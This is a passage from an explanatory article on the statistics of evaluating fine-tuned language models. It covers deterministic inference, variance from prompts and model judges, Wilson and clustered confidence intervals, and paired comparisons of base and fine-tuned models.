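Yuan and colleagues argue that low precision also adds noise when models sample their answers, but their results show no extra noise from rounding. When they averaged 16 sampled answers per question, the 7B model's score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six setups. Sampling alone would produce about 6.3/√16, or 1.6 points. With 64 answers per question, the expected figure is 0.8, and they observed 0.4 in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. The lack of extra noise makes sense because rounding mostly swaps one random path for another that is no more likely to be right.

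### What batch-invariant software costs and fixes

Software is batch-invariant if it processes a request identically whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting the three operations in a model that add up long lists of numbers, and all 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical. A test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved batch-invariant version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that batch invariance slows SGLang, a widely used program for running models, by 34% on average. SGLang also added a seed for each request, which makes sampled answers repeatable above temperature zero. vLLM, the main open-source alternative to SGLang, supports batch invariance on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, according to its *Batch Invariance* documentation.

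The slowdown from making answers repeatable depends on the workload. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second on a server handling 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second. Their own system generates all text with the fast method. For requests that need repeatable answers, it then rechecks the text in fixed-size groups and regenerates any tokens that differ.

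In November 2026, Xin and colleagues found that the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. Their own system, which keeps the fast routines but fixes in advance which ones the server uses, took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the shape of the batch, with an overhead of 5% to 7%. Research systems can therefore make evaluations repeatable with much less overhead than the built-in modes.

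These guarantees hold only within one deployment, and moving the same model to a different number of GPUs can change the results again. Higher precision helps more in that case, but running entirely in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues reduce memory use by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to FP32 only for the calculation. With this method, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between setups, compared with more than 90% in BF16 for the 7B model on MATH500.

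A repeatable score helps people find bugs and check each other's results, but it isn't necessarily precise, because the way near-ties fall is still partly luck. Fine-tuning changes the weights slightly, which can tip a near-tie just as rounding can. Even a training run that taught the model nothing would therefore flip some grades, and a deterministic server would reproduce exactly the same flips each time the two checkpoints were rerun. Sampling several answers per question exposes this noise and averages much of it away.

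### Clusters and evaluation frameworks

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs and memory. On AIME'24, scores differed by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B and 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. They report that the differences persist after averaging over several seeds, and attribute them to hardware and software.

Much of this may be answer noise. The study uses ten seeds by default for AIME'24, and single runs of these models have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so each cluster's average would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. The highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by 4.4 points even if the clusters were identical. A gap of at least 6 points would occur by chance about one time in five, and a gap of at least 8 points about one time in 40. The 8-point gap is some evidence of a real difference,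 but weaker than the one-in-40 figure suggests because it was the largest gap reported.

A better test would be to run several separate groups of ten seeds on one cluster and check whether the groups differ less than the clusters do. If a large gap between clusters exceeded the differences between groups, rounding would be an unlikely explanation, since there is no obvious reason it would make correct answers more likely. A difference in software versions or settings would be more plausible.

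The number format is one such setting. When Du and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-3B between BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware, 19% of its GSM8K answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Even if neither format were better, flips at that rate on 500 questions would give the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

Evaluation frameworks are programs that build the prompts, run the model and grade the answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two of them, lighteval and evalchemy, on AIME'24 with the same hardware, decoding settings and three seeds. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% in both, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% in lighteval and 17.7% in evalchemy. That 4.5-point gap is larger than the 1 to 2 points they describe as typical of framework differences. But with three seeds, sampling noise would produce a gap that large about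 one time in twelve, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the framework mattered.

An evaluation framework can also bias scores, unlike rounding. For example, a grading program that requires an exact match will mark "0.5" wrong if the answer key has "1/2".

### Prompt wording, answer extraction and model judges

Prompt wording has a modest effect on scores when answers are easy to extract, but a much larger one when they aren't. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing tested several prompts on MMLU. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and prompt effects made up only 2.7% of the variance of the overall score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses hit the length limit before giving an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have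 raised the share of variance due to prompts to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth prompt because it no longer measured the same thing.

Behavioural tests often have no answer key, so developers commonly use another language model to judge whether a fine-tuned model's responses are safer, more helpful or less biased. The score then depends on which judge they choose and what instructions they give it.

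Messing calls the combined uncertainty from all these choices total evaluation error. The idea comes from survey research, which treats question wording and interviewers as sources of error alongside the choice of respondents. A shortened version of the formula, for *N* test items, *V* prompt wordings, *M* judges and *R* repeats, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{judge}}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}\times\text{judge}}}{VM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVMR}$$

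The item-by-judge term covers disagreement about particular responses, for example when two judges are equally strict overall but object to different things. The prompt-by-judge term covers prompt wordings that make one judge stricter and leave another unchanged.

With one prompt and one judge, *V* and *M* are both 1. Adding items shrinks every term with *N* in the denominator, but not the prompt, judge and prompt-by-judge terms. Suppose judges differ in average strictness by a standard deviation of 3 points, and 500 items give an ordinary standard error of 2.2 points, for a total error of 3.7. With 5,000 items the ordinary standard error falls to 0.7, but the total only falls to 3.1. A 95% interval that ignores variation between judges would contain the average verdict of all such judges 76% of the time with 500 items and 35% of the time with 5,000. The larger test gives a more precise result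 for one judge and prompt. That is enough if the claim concerns only that judge and prompt, but people who claim that a model has become safer usually mean it more broadly.

Messing demonstrated this on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better, by replacing the voters with model judges. In the simulation, intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained the average over three judges and five prompts only 78% of the time.

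The judge was also the main source of error on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Messing had three models judge 141 responses from four other models. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance, and adding the two interaction terms raised the judges' share to 73%. Prompt wording by itself made up less than 0.5%. These percentages are rough because three judges are very few for estimating how much judges differ in general. However, the judges' share stayed between 68% and 83% whichever judge Messing left out.

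The remedy is to spend some of the evaluation budget on using different prompts and judges. Messing recommends a small pilot of every combination of a few prompts and judges, followed by a full evaluation that averages over whichever factor varied most. For AILuminate, the statistical model predicted that three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5% and cost 120 times as much as the original design.

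Averaging can also make the verdicts more accurate. On Chatbot Arena, a single judge rating responses from 1 to 5 agreed with the human voter 67.0% of the time. When Messing averaged over judges and prompts, agreement rose to 72.5%. Averaging can't correct a bias that all the judges share, so some human grading is still necessary as a check.

### What cancels when both models share a setup

Most fine-tuning studies care about the difference between two scores, and some of these errors cancel when both models go through the same evaluation. The score of model *m* in setup *s* can be written as

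$$S_{ms} = A_m + B_s + C_{ms} + \text{noise}$$

where $A_m$ is the model's average level across setups, $B_s$ is the amount by which the setup raises or lowers every model's score, and $C_{ms}$ is any extra effect on this model in particular. Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes $B_s$ but leaves the difference between the two $C_{ms}$ terms.

| Factor | What cancels | What can remain |
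|---|---|---|
| Batching and rounding | Very little | Each model's own flipped answers |
| Hardware and number format | Any shift common to both models | Flipped answers, and a format that suits one model better |
| Prompt wording | The general difficulty of the wording | An advantage for the model trained on similar prompts |
| Answer extraction and length limit | Errors equally common in both models | Errors that training makes more or less frequent |
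| Model judge | General strictness | A preference for the style that one model uses |

A judge that marks every response down by 5 points doesn't affect the comparison, but one that favors long answers gives the fine-tuned model extra points for length alone if training made its answers longer. Messing acknowledges that total evaluation error doesn't yet include this interaction between the judge and the model under test. It may be the most important term for fine-tuning, because training often changes style.

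A token limit can also lower a trained model's score if training makes its answers longer. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on solutions from a larger model, and it picked up that model's wordy style, which raised the share of answers that hit the token limit from 16.5% to 65.3%. Because cut-off answers counted as wrong, the most effective training method appeared to destroy the most existing ability. This error occurred even though both checkpoints had the same limit. Recording how many answers each checkpoint leaves unfinished would reveal it.

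Prompt templates create a similar problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models do best with their own chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the reply, while some base models may do better without one. A shared template can therefore exaggerate the gain from fine-tuning, and giving each model its best template is often fairer. The gap between two models can also change with the evaluation framework, even when both models are tested in the same one. In the comparison of lighteval and evalchemy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B led S1.1-7B by 4.4 points in one framework and 8.9 in the other.

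Messing estimated the size of such interactions for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks. Each model works through a harness, the software that supplies its tools and instructions. Across 17 models and six harnesses, the extra effect of a particular harness on a particular model had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A gap between two models in one harness would then differ from their average gap across harnesses by about 5 points (3.5 × √2). A base model and its fine-tuned version are probably more alike than two unrelated models, so their gap should vary less, but checking this requires testing both in a second harness or with a second judge.

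## Confidence intervals and clustered standard errors for one score

The right error bar for a benchmark score depends on the claim the score has to support. For a claim about ability, Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a hypothetical, infinite population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, calls this population a "question universe".

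### The population behind the questions

The standard error for the benchmark claim should leave out question noise. The usual formula includes it, and NIST found on GPQA-Diamond that the resulting intervals are much too wide for that claim. If answer noise made up half the variance, the correct standard error for the base model that scored 60% on 500 questions would be about 1.5 points instead of 2.2.

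The difference between the two standard errors varies from test to test. The models NIST tested averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. On "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, they answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than others. On "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, they answered each question less consistently, and their scores varied less between questions. A score for the fixed set of questions is therefore more certain on the penguin task, even though the usual formula gives both tasks the same standard error for the same number of questions.

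One objection to the ability claim is that nobody drew the questions at random. A committee writes the AIME problems, and there is no list of all the problems it might have written. The interval therefore depends on the assumption that another benchmark made in the same way would have a similar mix of questions, and it covers only questions of that kind. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that a tighter interval is not evidence that performance carries over to other task formats or to real use.

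Some evaluations actually draw their questions at random from a larger, finite set. Suppose a developer saves money by running a random 500 questions from a 1,000-question benchmark and wants to know the score on all 1,000. The sample contains half of the population, so the question variance is multiplied by 1 − 500/1,000. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the standard error falls from 2.2 points to 1.5.

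### The standard error of an average

If question $i$ has the score $s_i$, the average over $n$ questions is $\bar s$, and the questions are independent, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

The sum divided by $n-1$ is the variance of the question scores, and dividing by $n$ turns it into the variance of their average. When every score is 0 or 1, the formula simplifies (apart from a negligible difference between $n$ and $n-1$) to

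$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar s(1-\bar s)}{n}}$$

For 60% on 500 questions, this gives the familiar 2.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from 55.7% to 64.3%.

The short formula always overstates the standard error when answers earn partial credit, because scores between 0 and 1 with a given average vary most when every score is 0 or 1. If the 500 scores averaged 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the true standard error would be 1.3 points, but the short formula would give 2.2. Miller found this mistake in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which applied the short formula to fractional scores. The formula also overstates the standard error when a developer samples several answers per question and enters the overall average, unless each question's answers are all right or all wrong.

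NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which other fields have long used. These use all the models' answers together to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability. With 22 models, they gave narrower intervals for accuracy on the wider population than the simple formula did. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, and a study that compares only a base model with one fine-tuned version has much less data for estimating question difficulty.

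### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates a standard error by simulation. In the 500-question example, a program draws 500 questions from the benchmark with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the score on that set and repeats the process, typically thousands of times. The standard deviation of the simulated scores is the standard error, and the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is a 95% interval.

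For an average of right-or-wrong marks, bootstrapping gives the same standard error as the formula but takes longer. Each draw has a 60% chance of picking a question that the model answered correctly, so the standard deviation of the simulated scores is also 2.2 points. OpenAI's evaluation framework bootstraps its standard errors, but Miller regards this as unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

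The F1 score is one such statistic. It combines precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds. The general formula applies when a benchmark computes an F1 score for each question and averages them. But when a developer computes a single F1 score from the counts over the whole test, there are no question scores to average, so the formula doesn't apply and the bootstrap is a natural choice.

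The bootstrap doesn't fix small samples, because it only resamples the answers it has. If a model gets 30 out of 30, every resampled score is 100% and the interval has no width. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost all of its simulations with 15 to 100 test items. One smoothed version reached 95% coverage on ratings and continuous scores, but its intervals became too wide as the sample grew. Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

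### Small benchmarks

The "plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" rule relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions, and note that specialised benchmarks are often smaller. Even in a large benchmark, a score may rest on few questions when papers report categories separately. FrontierMath, for example, has about 300 research-level problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

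To test the rule, they simulated models by drawing 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 100%. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Coverage was worse on smaller benchmarks, and the bootstrap also did poorly.

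The normal interval's coverage tends to fall below its average when the true accuracy is near 0% or 100%. With 100 questions, a 95% interval covers the true accuracy about 95% of the time if that accuracy is 60%, but only 88% of the time if it is 95%. The interval's reliability therefore depends less on the number of questions than on the number of right or wrong answers, whichever is smaller, and a fine-tuned model that scores 97% on 500 questions has only 15 wrong answers.

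Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval works by considering every possible true accuracy $p$ and keeping those that fit the observed score $\hat p$:

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The normal interval calculates the standard error from the observed score, which may be misleadingly close to 100%. The Wilson interval calculates it from each candidate accuracy instead. Solving for $p$, with $z = 1.96$, gives

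$$\frac{n\hat p + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+z^2/4}$$

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing the evaluator's beliefs about the accuracy before the test. If the prior treats all accuracies as equally likely, the updated distribution after $S$ correct answers out of $n$ is $\text{Beta}(1 + S, 1 + n - S)$, and the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval. A confidence interval doesn't have this meaning, although people often read it that way.

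For a model that answers 27 of 30 questions correctly, or all 30, a third alternative is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true accuracy.

| Method | 27 of 30 correct | 30 of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.3% to 100.7% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 74.4% to 96.5% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 74.2% to 96.4% | 88.8% to 99.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 73.5% to 97.9% | 88.4% to 100% |

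With 27 of 30 correct, the upper end of the normal interval is above 100%, which is impossible, but the lower end may be more misleading. A developer who needs at least 75% accuracy would conclude from the normal interval that the model passes, while the other three intervals leave it in doubt. If the true accuracy is 90%, the normal interval on 30 questions contains it 81% of the time and the Wilson interval 97%.

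The simulations of Bowyer and colleagues somewhat favour the Bayesian interval because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When they simulated models that were mostly good or mostly bad, the Bayesian intervals usually still did at least as well as the normal ones. The Wilson interval also performed well without using a prior, which makes it the stronger recommendation. Arawjo's simulations also support it for right-or-wrong scores. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and the similar Agresti-Coull interval are all reasonable, though Clopper-Pearson is slightly wider.

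The Wilson interval is as easy to compute as the normal interval and also works on large benchmarks, so there is little reason to look for the exact benchmark size at which the normal interval becomes safe. For 300 correct out of 500, the Wilson interval runs from 55.6% to 64.2%, within about 0.1 points of the normal interval at each end.

The Wilson formula needs independent right-or-wrong marks, so it doesn't cover partial credit or averages of repeated answers. For fractional scores on small tests, Arawjo recommends a t interval on the logit scale, which stretches the range near 0 and 1 so the interval stays between them. There is less evidence about small benchmarks with several answers per question, a common design for AIME. Arawjo's software includes intervals for this case but leaves their validation to later work. It prints no statistics below 15 items.

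### Questions that come in groups

All of these intervals assume that each question is a separate draw from the population. Many benchmarks break this assumption. A reading test may ask five questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of them wrong. Five such questions contain less information than five questions about different passages.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which the social sciences have used for decades. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$, then

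$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

The first term is the ordinary squared standard error. The triple sum covers every pair of different questions within each group. Each product is positive if the model scored above its overall average on both questions or below it on both, and negative if it scored above on one and below on the other. Pairs from different groups are left out because the formula assumes the groups are independent.

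If questions in the same group are no more alike than other questions, the positive and negative products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. At the other extreme, the model gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. Questions after the first in each group then add no information, and the formula gives the standard error for a test with one question per group.

Apart from the same negligible difference between $n$ and $n-1$, the formula adds up the deviations $s_{i,c}-\bar s$ within each group, squares each total, sums the squares over the groups, and divides the square root of that sum by $n$. Suppose the 500 questions in the example come from 100 passages with five questions each, and the average score is 0.6. A passage with all five answers right has a total of 5 × 0.4 = 2 and contributes 4 to the sum of squares. A passage with all five wrong has a total of −3 and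 contributes 9, while a passage with three right and two wrong contributes nothing. The average contribution per passage would be 1.2 if the questions were unrelated, and 6, five times as much, if the answers in each passage were either all right or all wrong.

When the groups all have $m$ questions and the correlation between scores in the same group is $\rho$, the clustered standard error is approximately

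$$\mathrm{SE}\times\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Survey statisticians call the quantity under the square root the design effect. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error rises from 2.2 points to about 3.2, and the 95% interval widens to roughly 54% to 66%. The 500 questions provide about as much information as 227 independent ones.

Adding questions to existing passages reduces the standard error less than adding new passages does. Doubling the test to ten questions on each of the 100 passages would lower the standard error from 3.2 to 3.0 points, while using 200 passages with five questions each would lower it to 2.3. With only 100 passages, the standard error can't fall below 2.7, however many questions each passage has.

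Miller measured the effect of clustering for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column gives the within-group correlation implied by the design effect, assuming equal group sizes.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM (maths problems in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
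| RACE-H (reading exams) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

DROP has both the largest groups, with about 16 questions per passage, and the highest implied correlation. The number of questions varies between passages, which also raises the ratio, so the true correlation is probably somewhat below 0.54. On RACE-H, the ordinary formula would introduce little error, but an evaluator can't know this in advance, and computing the clustered standard error takes no extra model runs.

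### Choosing the groups

Anthropic advises clustering on the unit of randomization, meaning whatever the benchmark's makers selected independently. If they chose passages and then wrote several questions about each, the unit is the passage. If they translated one problem into ten languages, paraphrased it, or changed only its names and numbers, the unit is the original problem.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of clustering on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small mathematics model on them. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions each. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases,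 so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

Software tasks from the same code repository are much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 repositories, Qiu found that differences between repositories typically explained only 3.4% of the variance in results. Even a weak correlation matters, though, because many tasks can come from the same repository. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of from the whole benchmark raised the standard deviation by a quarter, so those 40 tasks gave about as precise an estimate as 26 randomly chosen ones.

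Repeated answers to one question also form a group. If every question has the same number of answers, clustering by question gives the same result as averaging each question's answers and then applying the general formula. If a benchmark has several levels, such as answers within questions within passages, the evaluator should cluster by passage, which also accounts for correlation among answers to the same question.

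Ignoring the upper levels can make an interval far too narrow. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated evaluations of agents that operate software, with repeated runs of each configuration and several configurations of each scenario. A bootstrap that resampled only the runs produced 95% intervals that covered the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and adding the scenarios raised it to 95%. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests models on strategic games, compared Wilson intervals that treated every trial as independent with intervals from a bootstrap that resampled whole experimental conditions. For its four individual models, the bootstrap intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide.

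### When there are few groups

The clustered formula becomes unreliable when a benchmark has few groups. It measures each group's deviation from the average of the same data, and when there are few groups, each one strongly affects that average. As a result, the formula tends to underestimate the standard error. With only one group, the deviations add up to zero, so the standard error is zero whatever the scores. With several groups the bias is smaller, but the estimate is still unstable because one unusual group can have a large effect on it.

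A bootstrap that resamples whole templates has the same weakness. In Qiu's tests, its 95% intervals covered the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. On SWE-bench, always with 40 tasks, resampling repositories gave coverage of 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and zero with one. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors gave too little coverage on small tests. A Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group did much better, though its assumptions matched how they had generated the data.

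The best remedy is to include more groups. When that isn't possible, Qiu suggests estimating the correlation from other results and using it to widen the ordinary interval. In a pilot on separate GSM-Symbolic questions, the correlation was 0.74. For ten templates with ten versions each, the ordinary standard error was about 3.4 points. Multiplying it by √(1 + 9 × 0.74) gives 9.4, close to the 9.2 Qiu observed. This adjustment brought coverage to 93–98% on the tests with grouped problems.

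The correlation depends on the model as well as the benchmark, so a value from a base model may not suit its fine-tuned version. The method also did worse on pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right, with 76% coverage using ten templates. The pilot needed more model calls than one evaluation, so it makes sense mainly for developers who will test many checkpoints on the same benchmark or already have earlier results.

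### Whether subjects count as groups

Benchmarks often sort their questions by subject, and models do better in some subjects than others. This looks like a reason to cluster by subject, and doing so can change conclusions. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala calls the gap between two neighbouring models unresolved if the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time. Treating the questions as independent left four of the nine neighbouring pairs unresolved, and clustering them by subject left six.

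One of the two pairs that changed had a gap of 6.6 points. Detecting it took 432 independent questions, but 13,621 after clustering. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, which sounds negligible. But the average subject has 859 questions, so the design effect was 31.5. (The correlation here is between differences in the two models' scores, which the next section explains.)

The number of unresolved pairs depended heavily on how the questions were grouped. Splitting each subject in two left five pairs unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved. Random groups left four, as expected. A pair counted as unresolved if its gap was smaller than 2.8 standard errors, whereas the usual threshold for significance is 1.96. The 6.6-point gap was about 2.6 standard errors after clustering, so it was unresolved but still significant. The other pair that changed had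 a gap of 1.9 points, which fell from 4.0 standard errors to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that whether to cluster depends on how the data came about, so the correlation alone can't settle it. Clustering is appropriate for a sample drawn in two stages, first some groups from a larger population of groups and then members of those groups. It isn't appropriate for a sample of individuals taken at random from every group.

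They illustrate this with a simulated population of 10 million people in 100 groups, where a treatment helps in half of the groups and does equal harm in the rest. They drew 1% of the people at random, ignoring the groups. The clustered standard error was 0.100, 25 times the ordinary one of 0.004. Repeated sampling showed that the ordinary one was right. Every group was in the sample, so there was no uncertainty about which groups it contained.

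The subjects in MMLU-Pro are closer to this case. MMLU-Pro didn't sample subjects such as law and chemistry from a longer list, and a second edition would presumably cover the same 14. If so, the subject mix is fixed, and the difference between easy and hard subjects isn't noise. Suppose a 500-question benchmark has five subjects with 100 questions each, and a model scores 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% on them. Clustering by subject gives a standard error of 6.3 points, while the ordinary formula gives 2.2. If every new edition would have the same five subjects in the same proportions, the correct figure is 2.1, because only the variation within subjects matters.

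Qiu showed the same point on MATH-500, treating its 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level as groups. When the mix of combinations changed between draws, clustering appeared necessary, and the design effect predicted the extra spread fairly well. Ordinary intervals covered the true score 99% of the time when Qiu held the mix fixed. A design effect that fits the data therefore doesn't show that the groups are sampled clusters.

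Clustering by subject addresses the broader question of whether the result would hold on a test with different subjects. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) resampled MMLU's 57 subjects instead of its individual questions, which raised MMLU's median share of the variance in a combined multi-benchmark score from 9.0% to 86.7%. The paper presents this result as a sensitivity check, and Kotawala describes the MMLU-Pro analysis the same way, which is the right use for both. For the usual claim about skill in the listed subjects, the ordinary standard error is the better default, and the count of four unresolved pairs is more relevant than the count of six.

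It is harder to decide whether to treat repositories as fixed. A developer who wants to know how a model performs on the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified can do so. But most people use the benchmark to judge performance on software projects in general, and for that purpose the 12 repositories are a small sample of a very large population.

### Error bars in published results

It is often unclear which of these calculations published error bars show. In the undated blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo surveys charts from the period of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the charts with error bars showed one standard error on each side of the score. Google DeepMind used standard errors for a mathematics system. Scale AI printed a plus-or-minus figure on its leaderboard and labelled it only as a "range". The research group Epoch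 AI labelled its bars as standard errors in only two views of its interactive chart. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, was the only organisation Arawjo found that drew and labelled 95% intervals.

Anthropic described some of its error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without giving a confidence level. Taken literally, this means resampling the model's answers to each problem while keeping the problems fixed, so the bars support only claims about the model's performance on those particular problems.

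A bar of one standard error on each side covers the true value about 68% of the time, but Arawjo warns that readers tend to treat the bar as nearly certain to contain it. The problem gets worse when they compare two models by checking whether the bars overlap. Suppose the scores are independent and two equally long bars just touch. The p-value for the difference is 0.16 (weak evidence) if the bars show one standard error, but about 0.006 (strong evidence) if they show 95% intervals, and readers can't tell which applies unless the chart labels the bars. Two models can also differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, particularly if both answered the same questions.

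Readers who know the standard errors can still use them to judge whether a gap between two scores could be due to chance. According to the software company Vellum, Anthropic's launch table for Claude Fable 5.1 gave standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests whether a model can carry out a scientific investigation. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is at most 6.4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 27.9-point gap. In the same table, Opus 5 led Fable 5 by 4.3 points, which is less than one standard error of the difference.

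Vague descriptions of uncertainty are as hard to interpret as unlabelled error bars. Anthropic's summary of Claude Mythos 5.1 describes its accuracy on factual questions as slightly below that of Mythos 5, "within error bars". On its own, that phrase could mean that the gap is smaller than one standard error or that it is not statistically significant at the 95% confidence level.

Arawjo recommends clearly labeled 95% intervals, preferably drawn as bands that fade towards the ends, because readers tend to treat the end of a solid bar as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values. Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score, together with the number of questions and groups. A complete label for the example reading test would be "60.0% (95% CI 53.6% to 66.4%; 500 questions on 100 passages, one answer each, clustered by passage)".

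## Comparing two models on the same questions

A fine-tuned model and its base model are usually evaluated on the same questions, so their scores share some random variation. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy questions, both scores rise and the gap between them hardly changes. Unlike separate error bars, a paired comparison accounts for this shared variation by computing the difference on each question before averaging.

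### What error bars leave out

In the 500-question example, the 95% interval runs from 55.7% to 64.3% for the base model and from 58.8% to 67.2% for the fine-tuned one. A difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap, as they do here, though readers often assume otherwise. Intervals of this width stop overlapping only when the scores are 8.5 points apart. A test that treats the scores as independent requires a gap of only 6.0 points, because two independent errors rarely reach their extremes in opposite directions at the same time. A paired test may require 4.3 points or less.

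If two models' 95% intervals include question noise and don't overlap, the difference between the models is significant no matter how their scores are correlated. The intervals don't show how often the two models disagree about a question. A question is gained if only the fine-tuned model answers it correctly, and lost if only the base model does. If the base model scores 300 and the fine-tuned model scores 315, there are 15 more gains than losses, but the scores don't determine how many there are of each.

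| Gained | Lost | Correlation between the models' scores | Standard error of the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.8 points | below 0.001 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.81 | 1.3 points | 0.03 |
| 67 | 52 | 0.50 | 2.2 points | 0.17 |
| 126 | 111 | 0 | 3.1 points | 0.33 |

The two scores and their error bars are identical in every row, yet the evidence for a real gain ranges from overwhelming to negligible.

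### The variance of a paired difference

Let $a_i$ be the base model's score on question $i$, $b_i$ the fine-tuned model's score, and $d_i = b_i - a_i$ the difference. For right-or-wrong marks, $d_i$ is 1 for a gained question, −1 for a lost one and 0 otherwise. The average $\bar d$ equals the gap between the two benchmark scores, and its standard error comes from the general formula for an average:

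$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

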